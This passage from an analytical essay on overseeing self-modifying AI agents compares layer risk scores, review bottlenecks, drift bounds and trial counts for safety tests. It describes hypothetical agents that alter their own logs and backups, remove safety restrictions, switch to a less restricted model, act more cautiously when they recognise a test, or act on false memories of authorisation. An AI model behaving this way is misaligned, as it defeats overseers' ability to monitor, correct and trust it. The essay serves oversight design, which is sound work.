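All four quantities run from 0 to 1. Influence is how strongly a change in the layer affects what the agent does later. The 0.05 keeps the score finite for a layer that nobody can observe. A layer scores high if it changes often, has a lot of influence, and its changes are hard to undo and hard to observe.

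| Layer | Rate of change | Influence | Reversibility | Observability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The weights score 0.90 (0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20). Tallam also scores the model's original training (0.07) and its alignment training (0.08), which both happen before the agent starts work. The table has no row for scaffold code.

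Tallam calls the values illustrative and the score "not a calibrated benchmark", so it would be unfair to treat 0.90 as a measurement. But changing a single value can reverse the ranking. If engineers keep checkpoints and the weights' reversibility is 0.95 instead of 0.10, the weights' score falls to 0.05 and memory ranks first. Memory ranks above the weights whenever the weights' reversibility exceeds 0.39. Tallam's own overview lists checkpointing as a typical way to govern the weights, which seems inconsistent with a value of 0.10.

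Of the two reversibility values, 0.10 is reasonable for selective removal and 0.95 for full rollback. The same ambiguity applies to memory. With good snapshots, its reversibility could also be 0.95, which would lower its score to 0.05, almost the same as the score for weights. Memory therefore clearly ranks first only where engineers save the weights but not the memory. This is fairly realistic, since few of the agents in Ding and colleagues' survey offer any rollback.

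If we assume that scaffold code has a rate of change of 0.3, influence of 0.9, observability of 0.8 and reversibility of 0.9, its score is 0.03, about as low as for the self-description. But if the agent can alter its own logs and backups, reviewers can no longer trust what they see or what they restore. If that lowers observability and reversibility to 0.3 each, the score rises to 0.54.

| Layer and assumption | Score |
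|---|---|
| Weights, Tallam's values | 0.90 |
| Weights, with checkpoints | 0.05 |
| Memory, Tallam's values | 0.61 |
| Memory, with snapshots | 0.05 |
| Code, with logs and backups the agent can't alter | 0.03 |
| Code, with logs and backups the agent can alter | 0.54 |

The formula also has weaknesses that better values wouldn't fix. If reversibility is 1, the score is 0 no matter how opaque the layer is. But engineers only restore a checkpoint after they notice a problem, and by then the retailer may have paid a month of needless refunds. So a backup helps less when nobody can read the layer, and 0.05 is probably too low for the weights even with perfect checkpoints.

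Multiplying by the rate of change causes a similar problem for rare but serious changes. If the agent with access to its logs and backups rarely edited its code, at a rate of 0.05, its score would drop from 0.54 to 0.09, even though a single edit that switched off the logs could hide everything it did afterwards.

Tallam scores a whole agent by adding up the scores of the layers it can change. This leaves out changes that pass from one layer to another, although they are central to Tallam's argument. The self-description scores 0.02 because the file is easy to restore, but in Tallam's restoration experiment the agent didn't go back to its old behaviour.

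### Why a security survey gives a different answer

In their security survey of June 2026, Lin and colleagues divide a self-modifying agent into the model, its cognitive resources (prompts and memory), its tools, its self-design, and the population of agents it belongs to. They consider each part at five stages: setting the agent up, proposing a change, evaluating it, committing it, and serving users. Of the 25 combinations, they rate 17 as critical, meaning no effective defence exists, and 7 as high, and they find a partial defence for only one. They rate self-design as critical at every stage.

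Self-design includes the agent's workflow, its objectives and the procedure that produces changes, so it is broader than ordinary scaffold edits. Lin and colleagues rate it worst because an agent that can redesign itself can also remove its safeguards.

The two rankings differ partly because they concern different risks. Tallam considers many small, reasonable changes that add up to behaviour nobody approved, so how often a layer changes matters. Lin and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who can feed the agent a message, a document or a false rating, though they also list failures that need no attacker. An attacker may need only one successful change, so a layer that rarely changes can still be the most dangerous.

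The categories also differ. Tallam has no row for code, the layer closest to what Lin and colleagues rate worst, so code can't come first in that ranking. Lin and colleagues group prompts and memory together, while Tallam gives self-description and memory very different scores. The survey's ratings are also judgements, and with 17 of 25 combinations rated critical, they do little to separate one layer from another.

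In their survey's discussion of the model, Lin and colleagues call retraining "the most consequential and risk-prone" form of self-modification, since people can inspect and revert text but not weights. This is compatible with their judgement about self-design if retraining can do the most damage while self-design leaves the fewest defences in place.

### Weights, memory or code

The main argument for ranking weights as the hardest layer to oversee is that they are opaque. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) adds that no barrier separates the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests from those that hold its other abilities, so training on new work can weaken the refusals. The essay says a harmful document can be deleted from an agent's files, but likens removing a harmful pattern from the agent's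 weights to brain surgery.

That comparison is slightly too simple. Deleting a document doesn't delete the summaries and skills the agent has derived from it, and developers who kept the necessary records can remove a training example's influence on the weights exactly by replaying the training without it. But most owners won't have those records, and a reviewer can at least read the summaries.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents in production not modify their own weights at all, but it accepts new skills into the production library once they have been tested in isolation, put under version control and approved by a person. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a similar design for the credit industry, in which the agent may change only its scaffold. The system records the changes for outside parties and links each entry to the previous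 one so that tampering is easier to detect.

The weights are the easiest layer to keep unchanged if a company can forbid retraining. Memory is harder to freeze, because remembering past work is much of what makes an agent useful. It may change after every conversation, and anyone who talks to the agent can influence what it stores. Tallam urges companies to govern memory instead of treating it only as a product feature.

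Memory can also mislead an agent about what it is allowed to do. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes research on false memories of authorisation, which can lead an agent to take actions that nobody approved. The retailer's agent might store "manager approved refunds up to sixty days" after a conversation in which the manager only asked what such a policy would cost. An auditor who saw only the note would have no reason to doubt it.

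Much of the difficulty of overseeing memory comes from neglect, since engineers already know how to save snapshots, separate users' memories and record sources. The same survey describes MemTX, which distinguishes between storing a memory and accepting it as true, and records what depends on each memory so that engineers can make selective corrections. No comparable tool lets a reviewer read a lesson stored in the weights. Memory probably deserves more attention in today's agents, but the weights would be harder to oversee even for a very careful owner.

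Readable updates can still cause problems in combination. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) argues for changing text instead of weights because people can inspect and reverse each update. It also warns that individually helpful updates can interact and break behaviour that used to work, and proposes checking all the updates together. Approving each of the retailer's notes separately would miss these interactions.

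The argument that code is the hardest layer to oversee applies when the code includes its own checks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that modifies its own scaffold, and warns that the agent may remove safety restrictions or obtain the answers to a test without doing the task. The paper recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold and reviewing new code before using it.

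An agent that can edit its own code can also get around a ban on changing its weights. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own program, points out that an agent able to choose its model could look for a more capable or less restricted one. Editing a single line to name a different model might be enough to replace all the agent's weights without any training, so an owner who forbids retraining would also need to lock the choice of model.

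The same paper lists prompts, tests, tools, review rules and recovery procedures among the places where a change can affect security. These include both text and code, so access to the checks is what matters. In Ouroboros, a recovery mechanism responded when nearly all of the agent's uncommitted work disappeared. But the agent's own recovery features may change, so the design lets a separate supervisor stop, replace or roll back the system.

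If an agent can alter the checks used to oversee it, that access is the most serious problem, because it makes evidence about every layer less reliable. If it can't alter the checks but can change its weights, the weights are the hardest layer to oversee. If it can change neither, memory usually needs the closest attention.

### Changes arrive faster than people can review them

Tallam's rate of 0.20 for the weights suits a company that retrains its model occasionally, but not one like Cursor, which releases updates as often as every five hours. If the weights changed at the rate Tallam gives memory, 0.70, their score would rise from 0.90 to 3.15, or from 0.05 to 0.18 with checkpoints. Code can change about as quickly. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in two weeks, or about one every four hours.

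Memory and context can change much faster than that. Suppose the retailer's agent has 2,000 conversations a day and writes one note after each. At half a minute per note, an employee would need nearly 17 hours to read a day's notes, even without checking any against the conversations.

The best evidence on what happens when changes outpace reviewers comes from ordinary software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the company accepted. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and about 90% of the changes carried the company's label for AI-written work.

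The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of code changes | Before | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

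These percentages understate how much code people no longer looked at, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes at the start, the company had about 310 at the end, so the number without any human review rose from roughly 11 to 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses some defects and maintenance problems. It also depends on somebody noticing the fault, and people are less likely to notice a needless refund than a broken program.

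The study covered one company with generous budgets for AI tools, and it didn't test self-modification, because the company's developers submitted the changes. The problem could well be worse for an agent that changes itself after every task, since it doesn't have to wait for a developer to submit anything.

AI reviewers can take over some of the work, but there is little sign that they solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by a larger volume of changes. Its data are correlational, and its interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read. Automated review would still help the retailer sort notes, as long as the agent couldn't edit the reviewer's instructions.

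*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar decline in attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with detectable AI use and by 54% for the rest. This doesn't prove that people understand less, since AI may write more lines for the same job, but it is a reason to check whether people understand the changes they approve.

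The proposed comprehension audits would check directly whether people understand the work they are responsible for. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, releases that depend on the work would stop until somebody understood it. The proposal is meant for frontier AI companies and hasn't been tested, but the retailer could try a small version by picking an approved scaffold edit at random and asking the employee who approved it what happens to an unhappy customer whose order arrived 45 days ago.

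Auditors can find a widespread problem by checking a random sample of changes. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, auditors need 90 for the same chance. Sampling can reveal that approval has become a formality, but it won't reliably find a single bad edit among hundreds.

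### When an earlier safety test stops applying

A test result applies to the version tested. If a model's weights stay fixed, a test of it remains informative until the next release. The Oxford essay contrasts this with a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, users have a different model from the one that passed the test.

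In one of its scenarios, users occasionally object when the assistant refuses a request, and many turn out to have a legitimate reason. The assistant learns that it should usually comply when users object, and gradually refuses less. In another scenario, it learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers, so an earlier test underestimates what it can do. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than with ordinary users.

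The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes an agent whose weights change from one that only looks up stored information, because memory doesn't alter the weights. That distinction is correct for the model, but an owner needs to know how the whole agent behaves. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, the agent refused far less often once it had its memories, although its weights were the same in both tests. An agent's test results can therefore become outdated as its memory changes, even if the results for the underlying model still hold.

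What makes a test out of date depends on the layer:

| Layer | How often it may change | When an earlier test stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| Context | At every call | The instructions change, or a summary leaves some of them out |
| Memory | After every conversation | The scaffold retrieves entries that weren't there during the test |
| Skill library | After any successful task | The agent uses a new or edited skill, or an old one on a different kind of task |
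| Weights | From every few hours to never | The agent starts using any new version |
| Scaffold code | Every few hours in some research systems | An engineer installs an edit, or the same code runs with another model |

Taken strictly, this would mean repeating every test after every note. The Oxford essay suggests drift bounds instead. An owner would measure how far the agent had moved from the version that passed, and new tests would start automatically once it moved beyond a set distance. The essay also recommends logging what the model learned and separating the parts that may learn from those that must stay stable, but acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

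The difficult part of setting a drift bound is choosing what to measure. A small change in the weights can matter much more than a large change in the wording of replies, which may be harmless. For the retailer, the refund rate on a fixed set of complaints would be a better measure than the number of new notes. It should compare each version's rate with that of the version it originally approved, because small losses accumulate. In an illustration by Lin and colleagues, a loss of 1% in each version compounds to about 40% after fifty versions. At one version every five hours, that would take less than eleven days.

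Researchers might one day check the weights directly. If they knew which features inside a model produced its refusals, they could test whether those features survived each update, which the essay compares to checking that the brakes are still connected while the engine changes. This could reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changed, but researchers don't yet have mature methods for following such features through training. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote, also warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change.

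An agent that learns from all its conversations will also learn from its tests, so frequent testing could make it better at passing them without making it treat customers any better. The retailer should run tests on a separate copy and keep the results out of the live agent's memory and training data.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the retailer wants to show that its agent gives a needless refund in fewer than 1% of conversations. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that n independent test conversations contain no such refund is

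0.99ⁿ

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%. The smallest number that satisfies the condition is 299, so the retailer needs about 300 tests without a single failure. The same calculation gives very different numbers for other rates:

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one test fails, the retailer needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim about a 1% rate. Each check in Shao and colleagues' refund simulation used ten requests, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

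Running 299 test conversations is manageable for a new model or an edit to the scaffold, but running them after each of 2,000 daily notes would take 598,000 conversations a day. The retailer could instead let the agent write notes throughout the day but keep them out of its context until a nightly test. The whole batch would then need one set of 299 conversations, and if it failed, the retailer could test smaller groups of notes to look for the cause. The agent would learn a day later, which seems a minor drawback for a customer-service system.

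The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of those the agent will have, and that the evaluator recognises every needless refund. Neither is easy to guarantee. Suppose the agent is too generous only when a customer mentions leaving a review, and one conversation in a thousand includes such a mention. Then there is a 74% chance that none of the 299 tests does. The retailer would do better to write extra tests for situations it has reason to worry about, and report those results separately.

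Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A version that fails in exactly 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests by luck. If an agent submits twenty different versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and it keeps rising with more submissions. If each version that passes is tested again on 299 new conversations, a given version with a 1% failure rate has only about a 0.25% chance of passing both rounds.
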